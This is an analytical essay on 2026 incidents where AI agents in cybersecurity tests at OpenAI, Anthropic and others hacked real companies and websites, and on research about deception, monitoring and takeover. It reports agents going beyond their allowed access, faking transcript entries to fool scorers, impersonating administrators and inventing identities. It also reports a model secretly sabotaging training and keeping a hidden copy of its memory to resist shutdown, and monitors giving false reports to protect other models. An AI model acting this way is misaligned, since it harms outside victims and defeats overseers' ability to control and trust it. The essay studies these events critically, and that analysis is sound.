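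OpenAI describes a few agents that took destructive action to prevent the transfer of private data. It also describes one that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent, which had no more authority, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent dropped its objection and reasoned, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!"

Some agents altered records of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests of the method for altering records, but could not rule out subtler changes that it had missed. Whenever the agents gave a reason for wanting to tamper with transcripts, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. They made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which is the main source for the claims above about their motives.

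### How far to trust the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which covered the great majority of the agents that had used the board. Many transcripts were so long that the investigators didn't have time to read them all, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents and checked what they could.

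Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description. METR saw no sign that its AI assistants were lying, but was not confident it would have caught them if they had been. The investigators could not question the main research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

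METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says any removal important to the conclusions is marked in the report. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. They acknowledge that this worry affected some of the wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

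The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July. It did not cover the earlier message boards in training or the later break-in to OpenAI's own network. It also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It therefore provides detail on what the agents did that week and why, but much less on how OpenAI missed it.

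### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It began on 23 July, found signs that its Claude models had reached the internet and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents among about 141,000 test runs, the earliest from April. It notified the organisations concerned on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two victims it had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything.

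These agents already had internet access, so they didn't have to break out. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no connection, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left it open. As at OpenAI, the models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. Each was supposed to retrieve a flag from a fictional target.

In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Each time, it recognised that the company was real, but that did not make it stop. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 put a lot of effort into publishing malicious software in a public repository that programmers use. The software was available for about an hour before the repository's automatic defences removed it, and 15 real systems ran it.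 One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

In the third incident, an unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It eventually identified this target as real and stopped.

Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, among transcripts its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as bad.

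In July, Anthropic thought that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model were also much more likely to recognise the same computer output as real when they saw it on its own. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

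The company also partly withdrew the credit it had given the research model for stopping. When it re-ran the model, the model continued the attack in most attempts, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on the models' own statements.

Even so, the four incidents were narrower than OpenAI's. Each involved a single agent working on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything or to coordinate with other agents. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but it has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently. Anthropic also reported that a new monitor, designed to catch sabotage and recklessness by reading a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning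 that nothing was real.

### Google, Meta and a British test

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

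### Message boards and government websites

OpenAI's agents had also been using other people's websites without permission. From May, agents that were meant only to read the internet left messages for one another on a German programming wiki. They kept posting after the site's administrator began deleting their pages, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks. Outside researchers soon found more than ten other sites that the agents had used in similar ways. Using the sites this way did not amount to hacking, according to Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026).

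On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also visited US government websites over the summer. In the CNN story *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*, Bacon (2026) named the Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and described attempts to gain access.

OpenAI said that its agents had read public information on two SEC sites and data from the Commerce Department's Census Bureau. It found no sign that they had entered accounts or changed anything at the SEC. The one reported hacking attempt was against the Education Department's civil rights office. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the research lab Transluce discovered the attempt, which was rudimentary and failed. The agents appeared to come from OpenAI, and the department found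 no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

Transluce also found agents misusing other federal and state websites, though it could not clearly trace all of that activity to OpenAI. The incidents at the three federal agencies happened without OpenAI's knowledge, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing such incidents.

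## Which picture do the 2026 break-ins support?

Almost everyone who commented on the July break-in at Hugging Face thought it confirmed what they already believed. On 29 July, about a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Klonick sorted the reactions into three narratives. Admirers of the technology, including Hugging Face's own chief executive, thought the break-in happened because OpenAI's models were so good. People who worry about human extinction agreed but found this frightening. A third group, including several security specialists, thought it happened because OpenAI was bad at its job. One of them, Dan Guido of the firm Trail of Bits, called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

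Klonick mostly agreed with the third group. She argued that OpenAI had disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured the test, and that its announcement emphasized the models' relentlessness so much that the apology also served as an advertisement. She did not suggest that OpenAI had staged the break-in. She conceded that safety researchers had predicted this kind of event for years, while enthusiasts dismissed it as speculation. But she thought people could accept that the event had happened without accepting the researchers' explanation. She expected that explanation to lead Congress to regulate the wrong thing.

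Her reading is close to the owner-control picture, but it doesn't involve a catastrophe. She cited Andrea Miotti of ControlAI as an example of the extinction camp. He argued that the breach demonstrated the threat of superintelligent AI, and he compared frontier models to biological weapons.

Both sides took these positions a month before the detailed reports came out, and both can find further support in them. OpenAI had missed or dismissed signs of trouble since May, which is worse than Klonick knew. But her line that someone had "left the door open" now looks too simple. According to OpenAI, the agents got out in July through a previously unknown flaw in the software service, just after the company had blocked the flaws it knew about. Her line better describes Anthropic's incidents, where the internet connection was open by mistake.

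### "Rogue" agents and AI "civilisations"

The August reports also started an argument about wording. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" had arisen at OpenAI and that the third had taken over part of the company. Earlier that month, The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) had said that OpenAI's technology "has a mind of its own". The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility* pointed out that such language can shift responsibility for the incident from a company to the AI it built.

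This could have legal consequences, because a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026) that an inquiry that starts from the models' behaviour instead of management's decisions risks "building the company's defense for it". They describe the incident as 64 days of ordinary operational failures, from the first sighting of a message board in May to the last shutdown in late July. They also find it telling that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

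Their timeline wrongly links the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the alert of 27 June. METR dates them to July, so the staff who let the test continue in June were not looking at that message board. This mistake doesn't undermine their general charge. Their claim that there is no evidence the agents were uncontrollable is more doubtful. OpenAI stopped the agents once it decided to, but it had more trouble limiting them. After its repairs in early July, agents were exchanging messages again within about a day of the restart.

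In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport tried to make the agents less mysterious by explaining that each is a fairly simple program running in a loop. It asks a language model what to do next, does it, adds the result to its description of the task, and asks again. If a company chains thousands of these requests and automatically carries out every suggestion, it will probably end up with a garbled version of what it wanted, as in a long game of telephone. He concluded that companies should stop running such experiments, and that any damage is their fault if they don't.

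He also distrusted the quotations from the agents' reasoning that had alarmed many people. Studies have found that models sometimes write plausible reasoning that has little to do with how they reached an answer. Models are also more likely to imitate stories about machines getting out of control when a prompt mentions that they are AI.

Newport first explained the "swarm" as a standard technique in which one loop hands parts of its work to others. On 1 September he corrected this, saying that OpenAI had been running many hundreds of independent loops side by side. The correction matters because nobody had arranged for those loops to work together, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) makes a similar mistake when it says that the agents were coordinating "as they were instructed to do".

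The comparison with telephone isn't quite right either, because players garble the message by accident, whereas these agents pursued a passing score for days and tried one method after another. One of Newport's readers observed that describing the agents as having beliefs and goals produces testable predictions. For example, they would have had no reason to do many of the things they did unless they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. Philosophers call this the intentional stance, and taking it doesn't require thinking that the agents are conscious or that OpenAI is any less to blame. Newport's doubts about the agents' written reasoning are a good reason for caution about their motives, but the agents used stolen credentials regardless of what they wrote about it.

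Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism and then describes the agents' conduct with some alarm. On the German wiki, OpenAI's agents posed as an administrator by creating an account with the same name except for one Cyrillic lookalike letter. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to persuade one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

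People can reasonably dislike the word "rogue" and still be alarmed by the behaviour it describes. The word is accurate if it means that nobody ordered the behaviour, but wrong if it means that the AI is answerable for it instead of the company.

### Why the models' conduct worried people

Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that it was an open secret that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and that the best scientists and engineers in the world did not know how to prevent it. She wrote when people still thought the agents were after the answers to the test, but her argument doesn't depend on their motive. She also complained that policy ignores how companies use their most advanced systems internally, so she shares much of Klonick's diagnosis, but she disagrees about how much difference better management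 would have made.

In July, Platformer replied to readers who saw nothing to worry about. Some called the break-in a marketing stunt. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, answered that OpenAI had failed for days to notice its models hacking a partner, and he doubted any publicity was worth that. Others said the models were only repeating the science fiction and hacker stories in their training data. He replied that this should worry people more, since it would mean that stories about dangerous AI help to produce it. That is also a fair answer to part of Newport's argument.

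OpenAI's troubles seem to be part of a wider problem with AI, rather than the result of unusual carelessness at one company. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more cases of agents defying their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that every model in a recent study by the UK AI Security Institute tried to cheat at least some of the time. It also quotes Ethan Perez, who leads the alignment team at Anthropic, as saying that "no lab has a robust solution" to these problems. Perez was criticising his own employer as well as a competitor, which makes the remark more credible.

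So one careless company cannot be the whole explanation. All the companies might be careless, as the owner-control picture would lead us to expect. But poor supervision explains only why nobody caught the cheating, not why the models cheated.

### Six facts and what they show

Both pictures can accommodate the break-ins as a whole, so it is more useful to look at the main facts separately.

| Fact | What the owner-control picture would lead us to expect | What the superintelligence picture would lead us to expect | Does it tell them apart? |
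|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic had reduced the safeguards | Owners lowering barriers that get in the way of their work | Nothing definite, since a capable enough AI would get past full safeguards too | Yes, it favours the owner-control picture |
| OpenAI learned of the attack about a week late | Warnings that nobody acts on | An AI that hides its activity from people | Yes, it mostly favours the owner-control picture |
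| Agents knew they were out of bounds | Nothing definite, since an agent following a sloppy instruction could do as much harm | An AI that understands what people want and does something else | Yes, it favours the superintelligence picture |
| Agents cooperated though nobody had planned it | Many systems interacting in ways nobody foresaw | Copies of an AI acting as one | No |
| The assigned task involved hacking | Dangerous abilities aimed at the wrong target | Similar behaviour during harmless tasks | Less than it seems to |
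| Activity fell when many runs ended | An AI that stops when its owner ends the run | An AI that arranges to keep going | Slightly, in favour of the owner-control picture |

OpenAI tested safeguards after the incident. It found that giving its models the same software and standing instructions as its customers' versions could reduce their tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A separate program that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI tested. These results are preliminary and come from a company testing its own products, but they suggest that precautions OpenAI already had would have made a large difference.

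The break-ins don't show that the models' conduct was unimportant. The standing instructions tell a model to stay within bounds, so they work by changing what it tries to do, whereas a barrier works whatever the model tries. And a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company launches tens of thousands of agents, since a single agent was enough to find the Hugging Face credentials.

The late detection fits the owner-control picture better because the agents made little effort to hide from people. METR found that they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but only rarely, and weakly, about avoiding human notice. The agents left tens of thousands of messages on OpenAI's server. The agent in the British test, which invented people to deceive a real person, comes closer to the superintelligence picture, although that test's security alert did go off.

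The agents' awareness of what they were doing is the best evidence for the other picture. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched all its transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. It found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone. Some saw no easy way to report it, and at least one decided that reporting it wasn't its task.

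This is awkward for Gyges's view that the agents had orders to hack and simply chose the wrong targets. OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was the wrong target. (Anthropic's Mythos 5 is a less clear case, since it talked itself into believing that its targets were not real.)

The assignment to hack something did not create the agents' habit of going out of bounds, though it probably made the consequences much worse by giving skilled hackers a reason to look for weaknesses. The trouble at OpenAI began with a harmless task involving a spreadsheet. The company's report describes another harmless task, from training, in which an agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular time. The site had no such function, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time that way. Training scored this as a success. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds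 probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack.

The agents' cooperation is hard to interpret because it fits both pictures. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic quoted by Platformer, considers it the main reason for alarm. He described a culture of "emergent cooperation" that included self-sacrifice, and worried that AI systems may coordinate better and much faster than people. But OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they extended this habit to channels of their own. It found that agents had sometimes improvised such channels in training, and that training had reinforced this behavior. The unplanned cooperation therefore had a fairly ordinary cause. Perrow would call it an unforeseen interaction, while someone worried about superintelligence would point out that 1,200 agents with separate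 tasks began to act as if they shared a single project.

The attack shrank on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once. That is mildly reassuring, but it was a poor test of whether the agents would resist shutdown, because they probably had no warning and nobody was yet trying to stop the attack.

Ending the runs also did not remove what the agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found a signing key and some code that earlier agents had stored in the software service, and used them to regain administrator control. No agent had to survive a shutdown for this to happen, because nobody had removed the key and code.

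### Did the harm need both causes?

The two readings may be compatible. One sentence in OpenAI's own summary describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards" and their actions as "misaligned" with their tasks. Platformer had argued in July that AI companies are responsible for what their models do but do not fully control them. If the harm required both misaligned behaviour and weak containment, removing either would have prevented it, and it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause.

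The history at OpenAI mostly supports this. The failed escape attempt of 8 May was misaligned behaviour, but it did no harm to outsiders. The flaw that the agents used in July had presumably been in the software service for some time, and it harmed nobody until an agent looked for it. Even if the agents had still cheated, but in the simplest way, by submitting the flags they had worked out on the first night, they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face.

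Banks have long known about this combination. Barings, a British bank, let Nick Leeson both make trades in Singapore and keep the records of them, and the losses he hid destroyed the bank in 1995. People called him a "rogue trader", but his dishonesty and the bank's negligence were both to blame.

Unlike Barings, which had not taught Leeson to hide his losses, OpenAI had rewarded the kind of behaviour that led to the break-in during training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original instead, and the copy was scored as a success. OpenAI was therefore the source of both causes. Nguyen and colleagues are right that OpenAI is responsible either way, and calling the models misaligned should not excuse it.

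But a company can be to blame for an incident without knowing how to prevent the next one. A chemical company is responsible for an explosion at its plant even if no chemist knows how to make the process safe. OpenAI had neglected some precautions it knew how to take, such as reading alerts and running the monitors it already had. Nobody knows how to train agents that reliably stay within bounds, however, so for now that cause is harder to remove than the neglect. OpenAI says it is working on both.

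How strong containment is also depends on the model it has to hold. A sandbox that was adequate for the models of 2024 could be useless against a later one, even if nobody at the company had become more careless. The agents in July found flaws that the developer of the software service had not found. As models improve, an owner that doesn't improve its barriers will become less able to contain them, and at some point even very good barriers might not be enough.

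### What is left of each picture

The owner-control picture's account of July mostly holds up. OpenAI had warnings, the power to stop the tests, and tools that would probably have caught the attack before it reached Hugging Face. A more careful company would very likely have prevented the break-ins. But they don't support the claim that private AI is the more likely route to catastrophe, because the damage was modest, far short of a disaster, and the victim recovered quickly.

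The OpenAI case also counts against the simplest version of the owner-control picture, in which an obedient agent carries out an owner's sloppy instruction. The agents there went looking for weaknesses and discussed how to exploit them. A system that searches for gaps in its supervision is harder to supervise than one that merely makes mistakes, and no owner can supervise it well by occasionally checking a log. So anyone who holds the owner-control picture now has to care about misalignment too.

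The break-ins strengthen the superintelligence picture's premise that present training does not reliably produce the intended goals. They also give some support to the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources. To get a passing score on a test, the agents acquired passwords, administrator rights and the use of other people's computers.

Some of the agents' self-sacrifice is consistent with the related idea that an AI will try to stay in operation. One agent with a lot of budget left gave up its run for an experiment after concluding, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It expected to fail its task anyway, so continuing had little value to it. Other agents accepted some disadvantage to themselves to help the group and called this altruistic, which the theory explains less well.

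The break-ins don't directly support the premises that AI will far exceed human ability and that it could then defeat human resistance. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out within days. The events of July also don't show that a careful owner would have failed, which is the claim that most clearly separates the two pictures.

People who hold the superintelligence picture can correctly reply that these agents were nowhere near superintelligent, and that their case was always about much stronger systems. MIRI argues that a system too weak to take over the world gives little information about one that could. Anyone who accepts that argument, however, cannot also treat the July break-in as a demonstration of the threat from superintelligence, as Miotti did.

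## What do experiments and outside assessments add?

So many things went wrong at once in the July break-in that it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. But their agents work for invented companies, and a model might behave better or worse in a real one. Outside assessors look at real companies, but only at the parts the companies agree to show them.

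### Agents that forget the rules

A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software that runs an agent sometimes replaces the record of the agent's work with a summary. A summary of the goal and progress can seem complete even if it leaves out what the agent must not do. Ying and colleagues tested how much this omission matters. They count an owner as having lost control once an unauthorised action takes effect.

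They put five models through simulated jobs such as sorting email, rescheduling meetings and releasing software. The jobs were all legitimate, nobody was trying to trick the agents, and there was always a permitted way to proceed. The experiment varied three things: whether the job was urgent, whether the agent kept its full instructions or got a summary without the prohibitions, and whether it had the means to do something forbidden. Urgency made only a small difference. The other two made a very large one in combination, as the rates of loss of control over 1,200 runs show:

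| | Nothing forbidden was possible | Something forbidden was possible |
|---|---|---|
| The agent kept its full instructions | 0% | 9% |
| The agent got a summary without the prohibitions | 0% | 55% |

The zeros are built into the simulation, which doesn't allow the agent to take those actions, so the meaningful comparison is between 9% and 55%.

In a second set of jobs, one agent had to plan how to return a faulty website service to an earlier version, but was not allowed to carry out the plan. If a preliminary check failed, it had to wait for the person in charge of the release. The check failed, and the agent asked that person what to do when its summary included these instructions. When the summary omitted them, the same model changed the live service itself.

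Across the ten kinds of job in that set, agents without the prohibitions broke them in 62% of 250 runs, while agents with their full instructions broke none in another 250. Agents given summaries that kept the prohibitions also broke none in 100 runs, so summarising is apparently harmless as long as it keeps the rules.

This strongly supports one part of the owner-control picture. The agents needed neither bad aims nor unusual abilities, and owners can apply the remedy on their own with little effort. But Ying and colleagues removed the prohibitions on purpose and did not measure how often real software loses them. They warn that their rates are not rates for agents in actual use. They also presented the forbidden action directly to the agent, whereas a real agent might never come across one.

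Ying and colleagues give too little attention to the 28 of 300 runs (9%) in which an agent broke a rule it could still read. Keeping the rules in view eliminated violations in the ten kinds of job they tried later, but not in the first six. Even zero violations in 250 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which would mean hundreds of violations among tens of thousands of agents.

The models also behaved very differently once the rules were gone, with the most cautious breaking them in 30% of runs and the least cautious in 92%. In one job, two models received the same summary about accounts abusing an online service. One asked for approval before suspending them, and the other suspended five immediately. A model that asks when it is unsure needs less supervision, so a model's dispositions matter even when the original mistake is the owner's. And forgotten rules don't explain the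 July break-in, because many of those agents knew Hugging Face was off limits.

### Tests that tempt a model to deceive

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) studied models that understand their orders and object to them. They invented workplaces, had an AI play the colleagues and operate the tools, and adjusted the details until they found something alarming. They then ran each main scenario 20 times on each of about a dozen models from six developers.

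In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played the main research agent on an AI project. The team was about to alter a model in a way that Gemini believed would leave the model unable to withdraw its consent to further training. Gemini had objected, but the project lead had overruled it. In 11 of 20 runs, Gemini secretly interfered. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, it made the procedure do nothing, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when asked directly. It interfered openly in eight more runs. The other models tested interfered secretly only once in 220 runs, though many sometimes blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team.

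Another scenario was based on the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. Gemini had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator asked it to wrap up its work, it first copied its memory, and when told to delete the copy, it secretly kept another. This single transcript shows that the model can resist shutdown, but not how often it would.

Both results are about the AI's aims, and they are closer to the superintelligence picture than anything in the experiment with summaries. Gemini, which is not superintelligent, knowingly worked against what its operators wanted and hid that it was doing so.

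Some of the failures in these tests came from obeying the user. A fictional company founder asked his agent to tidy up the record of a $35,000 payment to himself that his investors didn't know about. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. GPT-5.5 tampered with them in 13 runs, but in one run it warned the investors from the founder's own laptop. Covering up a fraud on request fits neither picture of catastrophe, since the user gets what he asked for.

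A common objection is that staged tests invite the behaviour they find. The best-known example is a 2025 test in which models blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the test was to have "something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is a reasonable purpose, but it differs from finding out how models usually behave.

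Lynch and colleagues accept much of the objection. They were searching for failures and tailored the scenarios to particular models, so a low failure rate may only mean that they did not find a scenario in which that model would fail. In 12 of its 20 runs on the sabotage scenario, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test, more often than any other model did. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Mentioning a test therefore made no obvious difference, but there were too few runs to be sure.

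A model can also behave better than it otherwise would because it suspects a test. When Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its rate of blackmail rose from 0% to about 7%. Models don't always misbehave when tempted, either. In another scenario, where a model discovered that its company was misleading the public about safety and that its managers wouldn't act, models sent confidential information outside the company in only nine of 260 runs.

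These tests are good evidence that some models will deceive the people in charge of them under some conditions, but they provide little evidence about how often those conditions occur in real work. The break-ins have weakened the objection a little, because nobody designed those tests to tempt agents into attacking strangers.

### Does training in good conduct carry over?

The superintelligence picture assumes that present training can't reliably correct a model's wrong aims. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested some training methods on older Claude models. They started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three tests. The tests gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

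They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

The researchers then tried conversations in which a person had the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. These worked about as well as the largest set of direct examples, with one twenty-eighth as much text. In a separate experiment, they used stories about AI behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. These reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvements also lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning.

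These results are evidence against the most pessimistic version of the superintelligence picture's claim about training. Anthropic changed how a model acts in one kind of situation by training it on quite different situations, so the model was doing more than memorising answers.

In the same research, training a model on cases much like the test improved its score on that test but not its conduct in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never committed blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A careful company that relied on the blackmail test would have been too confident in Sonnet 4.5.

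Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating, as happened at OpenAI. They say Anthropic has used the methods on every production model since Opus 4.5. One of those, Opus 4.7, recognised during a hacking test that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. Whatever the training had taught it about blackmail did not carry over to that situation.

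By December, Anthropic's own researchers sounded less hopeful. Lindsey (2026), writing for the team that studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His post explains the team's priorities and is not an experiment, but he wrote it seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' paper and after the investigations of the break-ins.

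The two accounts are compatible. Some training carries over to some new situations, and developers can't yet predict how far. Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why their better methods work. Not knowing why might be tolerable for a model whose mistakes its owner can notice and correct, but much less so for one that could do permanent harm. Before the break-ins, evhub (2025) made a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic. evhub considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones.

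### Can owners rely on AI to watch AI?

No company has enough staff to review everything its agents do, so developers use other models to check them. Lynch and colleagues tested whether such a checker reports honestly when the consequences of doing so conflict with its values. Each checker read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because the work would have helped with mass surveillance. The checker then had to report whether Sonnet had complied, and the correct answer was always no.

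In one version of the prompt, the researchers added that Anthropic, or whichever company had made the checker, would use the transcripts marked "non-compliant" to train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 86% of 90 attempts. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a truthful answer no longer threatened the refusals, the rate fell to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74% to 3%. Only the stated use of the answer had changed, so the cause is much easier to identify here than in the simulated workplaces.

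Four models from other developers were wrong between 1% and 14% of the time. That doesn't show they are more honest, because the researchers chose issues that Claude models tend to care about. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 7%, but in most of the remaining cases it didn't give a usable answer, usually because it refused. Lynch and colleagues consider an open refusal acceptable. They were more troubled that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave a false answer 27% of the time when they explicitly offered it the option to decline.

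These results involve both the AI's aims and the owner's vigilance. An owner could assign a checker to every agent, read every alert and still be falsely reassured because the checker sympathised with the agent. Lynch and colleagues point out that their experiments produced both parts of this failure, though not in the same run: a research agent sabotaged work it objected to, and a checker covered for an agent whose objection it shared. A checker from a different developer would have helped in this experiment, but perhaps not if the two models had similar objections.

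Another difficulty Lindsey describes is that many checkers rely on what a model writes while it thinks through a task. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack. OpenAI's assurance that its current monitoring would have caught that attack early depends on being able to read the agents' reasoning, so it may not hold for their successors.

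An AI's abilities directly affect how much its owner can supervise, so a company that watches its models as carefully next year as it does now may still see less. Lindsey's team is trying to compensate by examining the activity inside a model instead of relying on what the model writes.

### How far could agents inside the companies get?

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a full loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. This offers some reassurance to anyone worried that a superintelligence is already hiding. They were less reassuring about reliability. Existing techniques make failures rarer, but not rare enough for high-stakes uses, and agents give people less chance to step in before a failure does harm. They also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers can more easily miss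 a dangerous ability before release.

Their report surveys research on AI in general. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests of the models, published research and an exercise in which it looked for weaknesses from inside Anthropic.

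METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It considered means, motive and opportunity, which correspond closely to the AI's abilities, its aims and its owner's vigilance. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust against a company's efforts to find and stop it.

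METR said only "plausibly", and it did not report that a rogue deployment had happened. Still, the finding gives some support to both pictures. The agents' opportunity to start a rogue deployment supports the owner-control picture's claim that companies supervise their agents too weakly. The finding also supports the superintelligence picture, because it was largely the agents' limited ability that would have kept a small rogue deployment from lasting, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

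The July break-in fits this assessment fairly well, although it was not purely a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself. The agents did a great deal without OpenAI's knowledge, but nothing suggests that they could have held out for long against a company trying to stop them.

METR could publish its findings without the companies' approval, unlike in some of its earlier work. But the companies could withhold private information, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the information was highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have dropped out without the public being told. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

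METR stands by its conclusions despite these compromises. The compromises would mostly have made the companies look better than they were, so they give little reason to doubt METR's finding that small rogue deployments were plausible. Its more reassuring finding, that agents could not have kept such a deployment going, depends more on whether the companies showed METR everything that mattered.

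## Could an owner's loss of control grow into a takeover?

METR judged in early 2026 that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it last against a company determined to stop it. If one did last, the two pictures might be stages of the same process, which would begin with a company losing track of some of its agents and end in a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over human institutions against people's wishes.

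Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR, argued in August 2026 that an owner's loss of control could grow into a takeover. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, but found hundreds working together. The takeover she describes would start with an ordinary lapse in supervision and wouldn't require a superintelligence until late, if at all.

### From a foothold to a takeover

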